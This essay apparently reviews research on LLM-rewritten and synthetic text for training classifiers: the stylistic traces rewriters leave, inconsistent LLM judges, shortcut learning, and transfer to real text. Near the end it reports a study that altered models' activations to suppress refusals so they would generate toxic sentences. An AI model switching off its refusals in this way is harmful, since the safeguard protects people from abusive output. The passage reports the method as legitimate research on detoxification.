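A shortfall that is the same at every level does less damage than one that changes along the scale. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a shortfall that changes with level in synthetic essays imitating learners of English. Nguyen fine-tuned Qwen2-7B to write an essay from scratch for a given task and a given score or proficiency level. The training essays had tags around each error to make the model's mistakes realistic, and a program removed the tags from the finished essays. Even so, the synthetic essays generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real essays at the same level. The gap tended to narrow as proficiency rose, and in one of the three collections it almost vanished at C2, the highest level. This is unsurprising, because a language model's usual English is much closer to a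 C2 writer's than to a beginner's.

An invented example shows why the narrowing matters. Suppose real essays at levels 1, 2 and 3 contain 16, 10 and 4 errors per 100 words, and a scorer uses only this number to predict an essay's level. It fits a straight line relating errors to level on synthetic essays, then scores real ones.

| True level | Errors in real essays | Synthetic essays, constant gap | Score for real essay | Synthetic essays, narrowing gap | Score for real essay |
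|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 0.5 | 10 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

With the constant gap, every real essay scores half a level too low. The differences between scores are still correct, so adding 0.5 to every score fixes them. With the narrowing gap, the best essays get the right score, the middle ones lose a level and the weakest lose two, so adding the same number to every score doesn't work. If the scorer can only answer 1, 2 or 3, essays at levels 1 and 2 both score 1. A researcher would need real essays from several levels to discover this, but synthetic essays are often made because real ones are scarce.

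Nguyen trained scorers on three sets of essays: real ones, the synthetic ones described above, and synthetic ones from a generator trained without error tags. Each scorer was then given a transfer test on real essays. On Write & Improve, a collection labelled by proficiency level, the scorer trained on real essays got 72.7% of levels right, compared with 69.8% for synthetic essays generated with error tags and 58.8% for those generated without them. The tags made less difference on the other two collections, and they gave no consistent advantage with only 50 or 100 training essays.

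More realistic errors therefore seem to help when there is enough data, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the narrowing gap. Nguyen compared error rates with those of real essays only for the tagged method, and the two sets of synthetic essays may differ in other ways. A trained scorer can also be closer to the true scores on average but rank the essays less accurately. On exam essays marked out of 20, the scorer trained on error-tagged generation was off by an average of 1.81 points, slightly less than the 1.84 for the scorer trained on real essays. But its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.600 with the true ones, compared with 0.677 for the scorer trained on real essays.

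### Errors made by the judge

A judge's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the text. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with 25 labelled examples in the prompt. They then reversed the numbering in both the instructions and the examples, so that 1 meant very positive. Each model's verdicts should have stayed the same, but between 8.5% (for GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of them changed.

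The models always chose the most probable token, so chance doesn't explain these changes. When Wang and colleagues allowed random sampling, for six of the ten models reversing the scale still changed significantly more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. The position of the examples also affected the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its verdicts when some or all of the examples came after the sentence instead of before it.

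These percentages count a change from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 1 to 5, and they don't show whether the changes go mostly in one direction. Direction matters for a graded corpus because changes in both directions blur the levels, while changes mostly in one direction shift some of them, with the consequences shown in the essay example.

Asking a judge to compare texts instead of rating them one by one doesn't always help, and the results depend a good deal on the procedure. When Labroo and colleagues had their judge rank all five texts at once, it put the first text in last place too often, so they switched to pairs and showed each pair in both orders. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, a method that used pairwise comparisons lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points and raised the share of verdicts that changed with the numbering by 27.8 points. Another comparison-based method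 cut that share by 18.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Reducing the number of levels was the only change tested to the prompt or model that consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Going from five levels to three raised accuracy by 25 points and reduced the changes caused by reversing the numbering by 16.3 points. Part of the accuracy gain comes from a coarser scale having fewer neighbouring levels to confuse. A researcher could still ask the rewriter for five levels and have the judge sort the results into low, middle and high. This would catch a level 4 reply that reads as plain advice, but not one that belongs at level 3.

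## What traces does a language model leave when it rewrites?

When language models rewrite a text, they tend to add commas, choose longer words and remove contractions. Researchers have measured such changes mostly by comparing human texts with ordinary rewrites rather than graded ones. Their results therefore show how a rewritten level differs from an untouched level 0, but not whether a trace gets stronger between levels 1 and 4.

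### Thirteen markers of style

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. Each model rewrote each story under three prompts. One prompt asked only for a rewrite, another asked for an improved version that preserved the meaning, and the third asked for an improved version that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone.

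The table shows how 13 markers changed under the first prompt, averaged over the three models. Cohen's d is the average change divided by a standard deviation, which makes changes in different markers easier to compare. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Kind | Marker | Change | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | Share of the text made up of the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
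| | Share of words such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Vocabulary | Honoré's R (rises with words used only once) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| | MTLD (how long a text goes on before its words repeat much) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| | Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| | Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| | Yule's K (rises with repetition) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Sentences and punctuation | Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
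| | Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| | Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Register | Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| | First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| | Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

Every marker moved in the same direction in all three models. The figure for dashes looks large because the originals had so few, but the share of stories with at least one dash also rose, from 26% to 72%.

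Some of these changes are large enough to distinguish rewrites from originals. With a d of 1.50, word length alone would do so with an AUROC of about 0.86, if it follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The pattern of changes was also almost identical when van Nuenen repeated the rewriting at different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness).

The traces also depend on the source text. GPT-5.4 removed contractions from the oral histories but slightly increased their number in the written recollections, which were already more formal. A rewriter that moves all text towards one register will leave different traces in chat messages than in business letters.

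### Length, sentences and format

Length is less predictable than word choice. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several models improve student essays and short arguments. The models shortened the essays by averages of about 4.7% to 37.4%, but lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%, apparently by adding detail. In a corpus containing both, average length could stay the same even though nearly every text had changed.

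*Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2025) compared six language models with four writing tools, including Grammarly, on 819 paragraphs from eight kinds of text. All six models shortened the paragraphs on average, and Aya-23 cut them by 24.8%. The writing tools changed length less overall. Wang and Spitz suspect that the models learned to summarise during training and still do so to some extent when asked only to rephrase.

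Models also change how a text is divided into sentences. Llama 3.1, the model Huber and Niklaus studied most closely, merged sentences three to eight times per essay on average, depending on the collection. They report shorter sentences in one part of their results and longer ones in another, so the mergers are the more reliable finding. In van Nuenen's stories, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude's rewrites had nine more. Claude's sentences also got longer on average under the same prompt, which implies that its rewrites were considerably longer than the originals.

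Format changes are rarer but easier to spot. Huber and Niklaus compared ten texts from each collection by hand and found that Llama 3.1 often gave paragraphs their own headings and sometimes turned loosely connected points into bullet points. If the source cited references, the model sometimes invented more.

### Tone and reasoning

The evidence on tone is mixed. Emotion words became more common in van Nuenen's stories, but the English arguments in *CLEAR* became slightly more neutral, with average sentiment falling from about 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. The short German arguments became much more positive. These results are compatible, since a text can gain both happy and sad words without becoming more positive overall. But researchers can't assume that a rewriter will always add warmth.

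Rewriting can also change how a text explains things. Van Nuenen found fewer words such as "because" (d = −0.47), more abstract nouns (+0.58) and more hindsight phrases such as "looking back" (+0.49). For example, a reply that advises cutting a paragraph "because it repeats your CV" might become one that mentions "redundancy", which keeps the advice but makes the reason less explicit.

### Loss of variety between authors

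Rewriting can also make authors sound more alike. To test whether an author's style survived, van Nuenen described each text by its word length and several measures of its character sequences, then found the original closest to each rewrite. Under the "improve" prompt, the closest original was the true source for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Picking one of the 300 originals at random would be right 0.3% of the time. Word-based measures gave similar results.

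The rewrites preserved content much better. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, rewrites and their sources averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

Rewrites can fail to match their originals without resembling one another. If every rewrite gained the same number of commas and long words, many would end up closest to the wrong original, even if the differences between authors were intact. Van Nuenen therefore also measured how spread out the texts were. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals in 45 of 58 features, but the average distance of a text from the centre of the group fell by only 9%. The rewrites did lose variety, but less than the matching rates suggest.

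For vocabulary, it matters whether researchers measure variety within a text or across a corpus. Wang and Spitz counted the distinct words in their whole collection before and after rewriting. The count fell by 28.9% with Qwen 2.5, 19.9% with Aya-23, 18.4% with Llama 3 and 2.4% with GPT-4o mini. It rose by 4.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.8% with DeepSeek R1. Shorter texts tend to contain fewer distinct words, which explains some of the reductions.

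The large reductions and van Nuenen's finding that vocabulary became more varied can both be true. If a rewriter replaces repeated uses of "good" with "strong", "compelling" and "polished" in every reply, each reply becomes more varied, but the replies all come to share the same three words. Gemini may have done something like this in Wang and Spitz's data. It increased the vocabulary of the speeches by 15.6% and of the literary texts by 13.6%, but the vocabulary of the whole collection grew by much less, which suggests that Gemini was adding many of the same words throughout.

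### Signals of an author's native language

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) studied a more specific part of an author's style by training classifiers to infer the author's native language (L1) from the title and abstract of a research paper. They used eight groups, with American and British English counted separately. The labels were estimates based on authors' names and the countries where they worked.

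They then had language models rewrite 1,200 test abstracts. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that the classifiers assigned to the right group before and after rewriting, averaged over three prompts. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Rewriter | Classifier | Papers up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | 72.7 → 38.0 | 64.0 → 36.2 | 63.3 → 42.6 |
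| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | 71.8 → 57.4 | 62.8 → 46.3 | 61.5 → 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | Gemma 3 12B | 71.8 → 53.5 | 62.8 → 41.8 | 61.5 → 40.0 |

Every rewriter removed much of the signal, but not all of it. The classifiers' errors were also spread unevenly across the eight groups. The precision and recall figures imply that after GPT-4o rewrote the newest abstracts, the classifier labelled roughly half of them Korean, up from about a quarter before, although only one in eight belonged to that group. When Gemma rewrote the oldest abstracts, the other classifier favoured American English instead. Rewriting can therefore bias a classifier towards one label as well as erase the signal, because the new style may happen to resemble that group's writing.

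### Which traces identify a particular model?

Each of van Nuenen's 13 markers shifted in the same direction in all three models, but by different amounts. The average absolute d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Claude also differed from the other two in its tendency to split sentences. Using several models to rewrite one corpus would dilute a tendency like that, but would do little to reduce the longer words and extra commas that all three produced.

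GPT-5.4 changed the style markers least, but its rewrites were the most predictable. Van Nuenen also used the older model GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict. The originals averaged 22.8, Gemini's rewrites 21.8, Claude's 20.7 and GPT-5.4's 17.7.

Small differences in wording can be enough to identify a model. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. On one collection of essays, a classifier that sorted texts by author had F1 scores of 0.88 for people, 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Classifiers that separated human from machine text worked about as well on unfamiliar subjects, but missed more text from models they hadn't seen in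 training. Models from the same family often used parts of speech in similar proportions, most noticeably in the LLaMA family.

These were older models, and most of the texts were new compositions. Rewrites might carry weaker marks because they keep some of the source's wording. Rewriting can also hide earlier marks. When a paraphrasing model called DIPPER reworded the machine-written texts, the F1 score of McGovern and colleagues' classifier fell from 0.992 to 0.761. This matters for corpora built from a chatbot's replies, since the rewrites may contain traces of both models.

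### How much can the prompt prevent?

Leaving the word "improve" out of the prompt made almost no difference in van Nuenen's experiment. The average effect size (d) was 1.11 with the word and 1.16 when the prompt only said to rewrite the story. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, which is still close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

This prompt was better at preventing additions than removals. It cut the changes in word length and emotion words by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Contractions returned to about their original level on average, with GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly overcorrecting, so a researcher who checked only contractions would conclude that the prompt had worked.

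With Claude, the request even made the stories more alike. Variation fell in 55 of the 58 features, compared with 45 under the plain "improve" prompt, and the distance from the centre of the group fell by 16% instead of 9%. In one story, the narrator simply becomes worried about a stranger online. Claude's version adds "Something inside me shifted" and several more sentences of introspection. Mentioning voice may encourage the model to write in a more expressive style of its own, but the experiment didn't test this.

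Other ways of wording the request have had limited success. Wang and Spitz tried five plain prompts and found that the results weren't generally very sensitive to wording, but they didn't try asking the model to keep the style. Utami and Sasano used three prompts, which asked for proofreading, a rewrite to high-quality publication standard, and corrections to grammar, spelling and phrasing. They describe these as increasingly strong interventions, though the third sounds milder than the second. They averaged the results across the prompts, so their figures can't show whether proofreading preserves more of the native-language signal than a full rewrite.

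A language model may change a document's style even when told to limit its edits. According to van Nuenen's summary of work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), prompts asking for minimal edits or only grammatical corrections still led to more formal, impersonal text with far fewer first-person expressions. An instruction to change nothing else may also have kept Chang and colleagues' rewriter from reaching the requested levels.

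Giving a model real text to follow seems to help it match the averages of human writing more than the variety. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article to continue, or the title of a thread from a forum for simple explanations. The models were writing new text rather than rewriting, but the task tests whether a model can match a style from an example. Llama 2 70B's Wikipedia sentences averaged 23.2 words, close to the human average of 24.9. However, its articles were nearly twice as long as the originals, and some ended with a summary, which is out of place on Wikipedia.

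The generated text also varied less than the human text on nearly every measure of syntax and readability, and it usually had fewer examples at the complex end. Real examples in a prompt could therefore bring a corpus closer to the right average and still leave it with too few unusually complex sentences. The average readability score rose for Wikipedia and fell for the forum, so Ju and colleagues concluded that the models were exaggerating the difference between the two styles.

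## How does a trace become what the trained model learns?

Training changes a model's weights so that it predicts the labels better. Whether the model learns a rewrite trace therefore depends mainly on how the trace varies with the level. Although thirty extra commas in every version would not help a classifier predict the label, it could do so from the number of extra commas alone if rewriting added one per level.

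### Constant, stepped and rising traces

Dashes became more common in van Nuenen's rewritten stories, so they are the example here. The table shows three invented patterns for the number of dashes in the five versions of a document. The last three columns give the AUROC of a program that only counts dashes, with ties scored as half.

| Trace | Dashes at levels 0 to 4 | Level 0 against 4 | Levels 0 and 1 against 3 and 4 | Level 1 against 4 |
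|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Slope | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A constant trace arises when one model rewrites every level, including level 0, and does the same thing each time. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to change. In one of their examples, the model had to change whether a film review full of typos started with a vowel. A reward model scored the original at −7.6, the rewrite at −5.6 and a rewrite of that rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also at −5.6. Correcting the typos made a difference of two points between the original and a rewrite, and none between the two rewrites. (Reber and colleagues were measuring what reward models respond to, using attributes with two values, but the same logic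 applies to training data.)

If level 0 is the untouched source, the same habit produces a step between levels 0 and 1, and a classifier trained to separate level 0 from level 4 can succeed just by detecting the rewriter. Including levels 1 to 3 in the training data makes this shortcut less useful, because the trace doesn't help to tell those levels apart. A step is also easy to mistake for a slope. The dash counts in the second row have a correlation of 0.71 with the level, and a straight line fitted to them rises by 0.4 dashes per level, although the count doesn't change after level 1.

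A slope arises when the trace depends on the level requested. Chang and colleagues' rewriter would produce one, because it made text more formal when they asked for harder text. Any trace that builds up over repeated rewriting would also produce one. Comparing rewrites with one another doesn't remove a slope, and Reber and colleagues' proof for their method has to assume that the off-target changes don't depend on the attribute.

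Researchers may not be able to see the trace. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two collections of web text filtered by similar methods. It classified 88% of texts correctly, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote both collections, classifiers trained on the rewrites still got between 66.0% and 83.2% right, depending on the prompt, so marks of the source collection can survive rewriting. In a graded corpus, these marks stay the same across levels as long as every source supplies every level. If researchers take their level 0 texts from one collection and rewrite documents from another to get the rest, the marks differ between level 0 and the other levels.

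### A worked example

Suppose two numbers describe each text, b for the behaviour and s for the style. The corpus contains equal numbers of texts from the bottom and top levels. At the top level, b averages 1 and s averages 2, and at the bottom level they average −1 and −2. Within each level, b and s are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The gap between the two levels' averages is therefore twice as large for style as for behaviour.

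For these distributions, the logarithm of the odds that a text comes from the top level is

log( P(top) / P(bottom) ) = 2b + 4s

The best rule is therefore to calculate b + 2s and answer "top" if the result is positive. For texts from the top level, this score has an average of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The average is 2.24 standard deviations above the cut-off, so the rule classifies 98.7% of texts correctly. Using style alone would classify 97.7% correctly, so the behaviour adds only one percentage point.

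The relation between style and behaviour may differ in real text. The table compares the accuracy of three rules in several settings, and the behaviour has the same averages in all of them.

| Test text | Average s, top and bottom levels | b + 2s | s alone | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus | 2 and −2 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Real, style unrelated to behaviour | 0 and 0 | 67.3% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
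| Real, style always as at the bottom level | −2 and −2 | 53.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Real, relation reversed | −2 and 2 | 9.0% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

The third row describes human writing that never contains the rewriter's trace. The detector then classifies nearly everything as bottom-level. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −4 brings its accuracy back to 67.3%, because it still ranks the texts as well as in the second row (the AUROC is 0.74 in both). The situation in the fourth row could arise with length. A rewriter may make flattering replies longer, while in real conversations the longest replies may be careful criticism.

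The damage depends on the strength of the trace. If s averages m at the top level and −m at the bottom, the best rule for the corpus is b + ms. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, its accuracy is

in the corpus: Φ( √(1 + m²) )

on real text with unrelated style: Φ( 1 / √(1 + m²) )

With no trace (m = 0), both are 84.1%. At m = 0.5 they are 86.8% and 81.4%, and at m = 1 they are 92.1% and 76.0%. A stronger trace always raises the first number and lowers the second, so a researcher who chose the version of a corpus that allows higher accuracy would choose the worse one.

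### Held-out texts and larger corpora

A held-out test set can't reveal any of this. Splitting by source puts new cover letters in the test set, but the same rewriter rewrote them with the same prompts, so style predicts the level there exactly as it does in training. The b + 2s rule scores 98.7% on the held-out texts and the b rule scores 84.1%, although the b rule is much better on real text.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *shortcut* for a rule like b + 2s, which works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails when the distribution changes. Its example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well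 on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original arrangement, so no test that kept that arrangement could show which of them the network was using.

In one of their real cases, a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the model predicted it fairly well until researchers tried it on scans from new hospitals. In a rewrite corpus, the rewriter's dashes show where an example came from, as the token did on the scans.

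More data of the same kind doesn't help either. With a small corpus, the learned weights for b and s will be some distance from the 1 to 2 ratio that is ideal for this kind of data. A larger corpus brings them closer to that ratio, which is wrong for real text. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed an almost identical model and found that even unlimited examples would leave weight on the style features. Nothing in the data indicates that these features' relation to the label will change.

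Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reach the same conclusion about single words. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should predict the label by itself, because its effect depends on the rest of the text. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They then model how biased collection makes a feature predictive. If a collector rejects a share r of the examples in which the feature appears with one of two equally common labels, the other label's share among the remaining examples with the feature is

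p = 1 / (2 − r)

A judge that filters a graded corpus can introduce this bias. Suppose 1,000 bottom-level and 1,000 top-level texts contain an exclamation mark, so the mark doesn't predict the level. The judge then rejects half of these enthusiastic bottom-level texts as too flattering. That leaves 500 bottom-level texts and 1,000 top-level ones, so a text with an exclamation mark now has a two-thirds chance of being top-level. Doubling the corpus gives 1,000 and 2,000, and the chance is still two-thirds.

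A larger corpus can make the problem worse, because it makes weak traces easier to learn. If a word occurs 100 times, one label has to account for about 60% of those occurrences to be two standard errors above half. If it occurs 10,000 times, 51% is enough. Gardner and colleagues found many such slight associations in a large collection of sentence pairs, including for common words such as "for" and "to".

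### When the rewriter handles the behaviour badly

The example so far assumes that the rewriter reaches the right level of the behaviour, with modest variation. If it often misses, b varies more among texts with the same label and predicts the label less reliably. Suppose the variance of b is 4 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The best rule for the corpus is then b + 8s. It is still 98.0% accurate on the corpus, but on real text where b varies just as much and style is unrelated to the label, it is only 54.8% accurate, compared with 69.1% for b alone.

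*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) derives this shift for a general linear model, in which adding noise to the feature that should determine the prediction moves weight to features that are merely correlated with it. The paper suggests that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like such noise. Flattery would then lose weight to length or punctuation even if the rewriter reached every requested level, because a model can represent those features more accurately than insincere praise. Labelling texts by the requested level makes this worse, because a rewriter that fails to flatter may still write more words when asked for more flattery, and length then predicts the label better than flattery does.

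The rewriter can also change too few of the features that make up a behaviour. In Joshi and He's account, an ideal rewrite reverses all of these features and leaves the style alone. Each style then appears equally often with both labels, as each genre did in the edited film reviews, so the best linear rule gives style no weight. But if the rewriter reverses only some of the behaviour's features, the rest also appear equally often with both labels, and the trained model gives them no weight either.

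A person can flatter by praising a cover letter or by keeping quiet about its faults. If the rewriter only adds praise and keeps all the criticism, the detector will learn to detect praise but not missing criticism. Joshi and He prove that a model trained on sufficiently incomplete edits can do worse than one trained without any edits. They saw signs of this in human edits to sentence pairs. After training on edits that only inserted words, a model got 55.0% right on examples whose answer depended on a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

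### Limits of the linear picture

A weighted sum describes many probes fairly well, but most classifiers are deep networks, which may rely on the style even more than the example suggests. In the example, the style gets a large weight because it predicts the label better than the behaviour does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the unwanted feature predicts the label less well but is easier to extract. It also used two normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1, and compared each trained model with the best possible linear rule.

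Linear models stayed close to that rule. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the easy feature, and deeper networks did so more. If one feature was enough easier than the other, a network could prefer it even when it was right 85% of the time and the harder feature was right 90% of the time. Hermann and colleagues worked with artificial data and images, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. Still, a trace isn't necessarily safe just because it predicts the label less well than the behaviour does.

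Another simplification is that b and s vary independently within a level. In a real corpus they may be correlated, because the versions inherit features from their sources. A constant trace can then reduce accuracy on real text, though it is still much safer than a slope. Suppose average wordiness is the same at all levels, but wordy sources tend to read as more flattering at every level, so that b and s have a correlation of 0.6 within each level. Wordiness alone doesn't help identify the level, but the best rule is now b − 0.6s, which corrects for wordiness. This rule raises accuracy in the corpus from 84.1% to 89.4%, but on real text without that correlation, accuracy drops to 80.4%.

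Real text also has thousands of features, and their effects depend on one another. Kaushik and colleagues concede that messy documents differ from a model with a few neatly separated variables. The percentages in the example illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the accuracy of any particular detector.

### When style is part of the behaviour

So far the example has treated s as irrelevant to the behaviour, which is reasonable for dashes and flattery. It is less reasonable for politeness, which is partly a matter of wording. A detector that ignored "please", "would you mind" and every other conventional phrase would miss much of what people mean by politeness.

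Correlation alone can't show whether changing a feature would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues this in reply to Gardner and colleagues, using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing the pizza with a film doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Conversely, negation may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so predict nothing, yet adding it to a sentence still changes the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that the features worth removing are those that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it, and that identifying them takes knowledge of the subject.

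For a detector, this standard is more useful than requiring every feature to be uninformative. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. In the bakery set, a detector should respond when "magnificent" is replaced with "decent", because that makes the reply less flattering, whereas replacing a dash with a comma doesn't change how flattering it is.

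Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add a distinction that fits politeness well. They consider two probabilities for each feature:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label.

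A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Please" often has some necessity, since "Send me the file by noon" is curter without it, but it has low sufficiency, since "Please stop wasting my time" is still rude. A good detector has to use such a feature together with its context. Joshi and colleagues found that removing features of this kind from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a similar dilemma in choosing the data, where too little balancing leaves unwanted correlations and too much discards meaningful signal.

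Whether the detector in the worked example is good or bad therefore depends on how the behaviour is defined. If s measures courteous phrasing, and real polite and impolite texts differ in it as much as the rewrites do, then b + 2s is 98.7% accurate on real text and using b alone is less accurate. But the rewriter may exaggerate a style that is part of the behaviour. Suppose s averages 0.5 in real polite text and −0.5 in real impolite text, instead of 2 and −2. The b + 2s rule is then right 81.4% of the time, less than the 84.1% from b alone. The best rule, b + 0.5s, would reach 86.8%, but nothing in the corpus would lead a model to learn it.

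No test can settle the definition for the researcher. One common test changes a property of the text and checks that the prediction stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this property as one that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant to the label, so two analysts with different ideas of politeness would choose different properties.

The rewriting prompt also helps define the behaviour, whether or not the researcher intends it to. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with additional relevant information produce rewrites that change different attributes. The second request makes extra length almost unavoidable. Similarly, a prompt that asks for "courteous, professional" messages would make formality part of politeness. A detector trained on the results might give a low politeness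 score to "Cheers, you're a star, could you send it over when you get a sec?", which most friends would consider polite.

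## How well do classifiers and retrievers trained on rewritten text work on real text?

In the worked example, a detector that classified 98.7% of its own corpus correctly got 67.3% on real text. Results from actual experiments range from no loss to complete failure. Most tested related methods rather than graded rewriting itself: rewrites that keep a text's label, rewrites that change it, and text that models wrote from scratch.

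### Rewriting posts that are already abusive

Privacy rules and platform terms often stop researchers from sharing collections of abusive posts. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) tested whether rewritten posts could replace the originals. They used one collection of tweets about three political topics and another of posts from several platforms. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite each post at least nine times, using prompts for either a paraphrase or a more informal version. The informal prompts were meant to counteract the model's tendency to use neutral language. Each rewrite kept the label that people had given the original.

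The researchers then removed near-copies and any rewrite that a classifier trained on the originals labelled differently from its source. They randomly chose one remaining rewrite per post and trained new classifiers on the result. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive posts. HateCheck is a set of test cases designed to expose particular weaknesses in hate speech classifiers.

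| Training data | Texts | Tested on tweets | Tested on mixed platforms | Tested on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, original | 2,161 | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Tweets, paraphrased | 1,444 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Tweets, made informal | 1,557 | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
| Mixed platforms, original | 3,013 | 0.540 | 0.791 | 0.338 |
| Mixed platforms, paraphrased | 2,435 | 0.629 | 0.787 | 0.351 |
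| Mixed platforms, made informal | 2,587 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.359 |

On real posts from the same collection, classifiers trained on the rewrites did as well as those trained on the originals, even though there were fewer rewrites. On posts from the other collection, they did better. Rewriting clearly hurt performance only on HateCheck, and only for the informal tweets.

Casula and colleagues suspect that rewriting removes words specific to one collection. The five words most typical of abuse were "CHEATER" and four swear words in the original tweets, but included "person", "individual" and "expressing" in the paraphrases. These look to me like the rewriter's euphemisms, which would mean that rewriting leaves different traces in abusive tweets than in others. Even so, the classifiers trained on the paraphrases did well on both collections.

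The filter may explain some of the improvement across collections. A third of the tweets have no paraphrase in the training data, mostly because the first classifier's predictions didn't match the label for any version. Many of these tweets were probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and removing them from the original data might have improved the first classifier too. The experiment didn't test this, so the better results can't be attributed to the rewriting alone.

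### Making neutral text toxic

Llama 2 only had to reword abuse that people had written. A rewriter producing the upper levels of a graded corpus has to add the behaviour, which seems to be harder than rewording it.

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had several language models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, after altering the models' activations so that they would not refuse. They used the pairs to train a detoxifier, a model that rewrites toxic sentences as neutral ones, and tested it on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with neutral versions written by human annotators. The main score combines how well the detoxifier removes toxicity, how well it preserves meaning, and how fluent its output is.

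The detoxifier trained on human data scored 0.481. Those trained on toxic versions of ParaDetox's neutral sentences scored between 0.428 and 0.459, depending on which model wrote the toxic versions. Those trained on toxic versions of negative film reviews scored only 0.322 to 0.362. Film reviews already differ from the test sentences, and Pletenev and colleagues found that adding toxicity to already negative text often distorted its meaning.

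They blame the overall shortfall on the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary of insults. The most common swear word in the human data occurred 6,080 times, whereas the most common one in Qwen3 32B's data occurred 15,413 times. The human data contained 390 different insults, more than any synthetic set.

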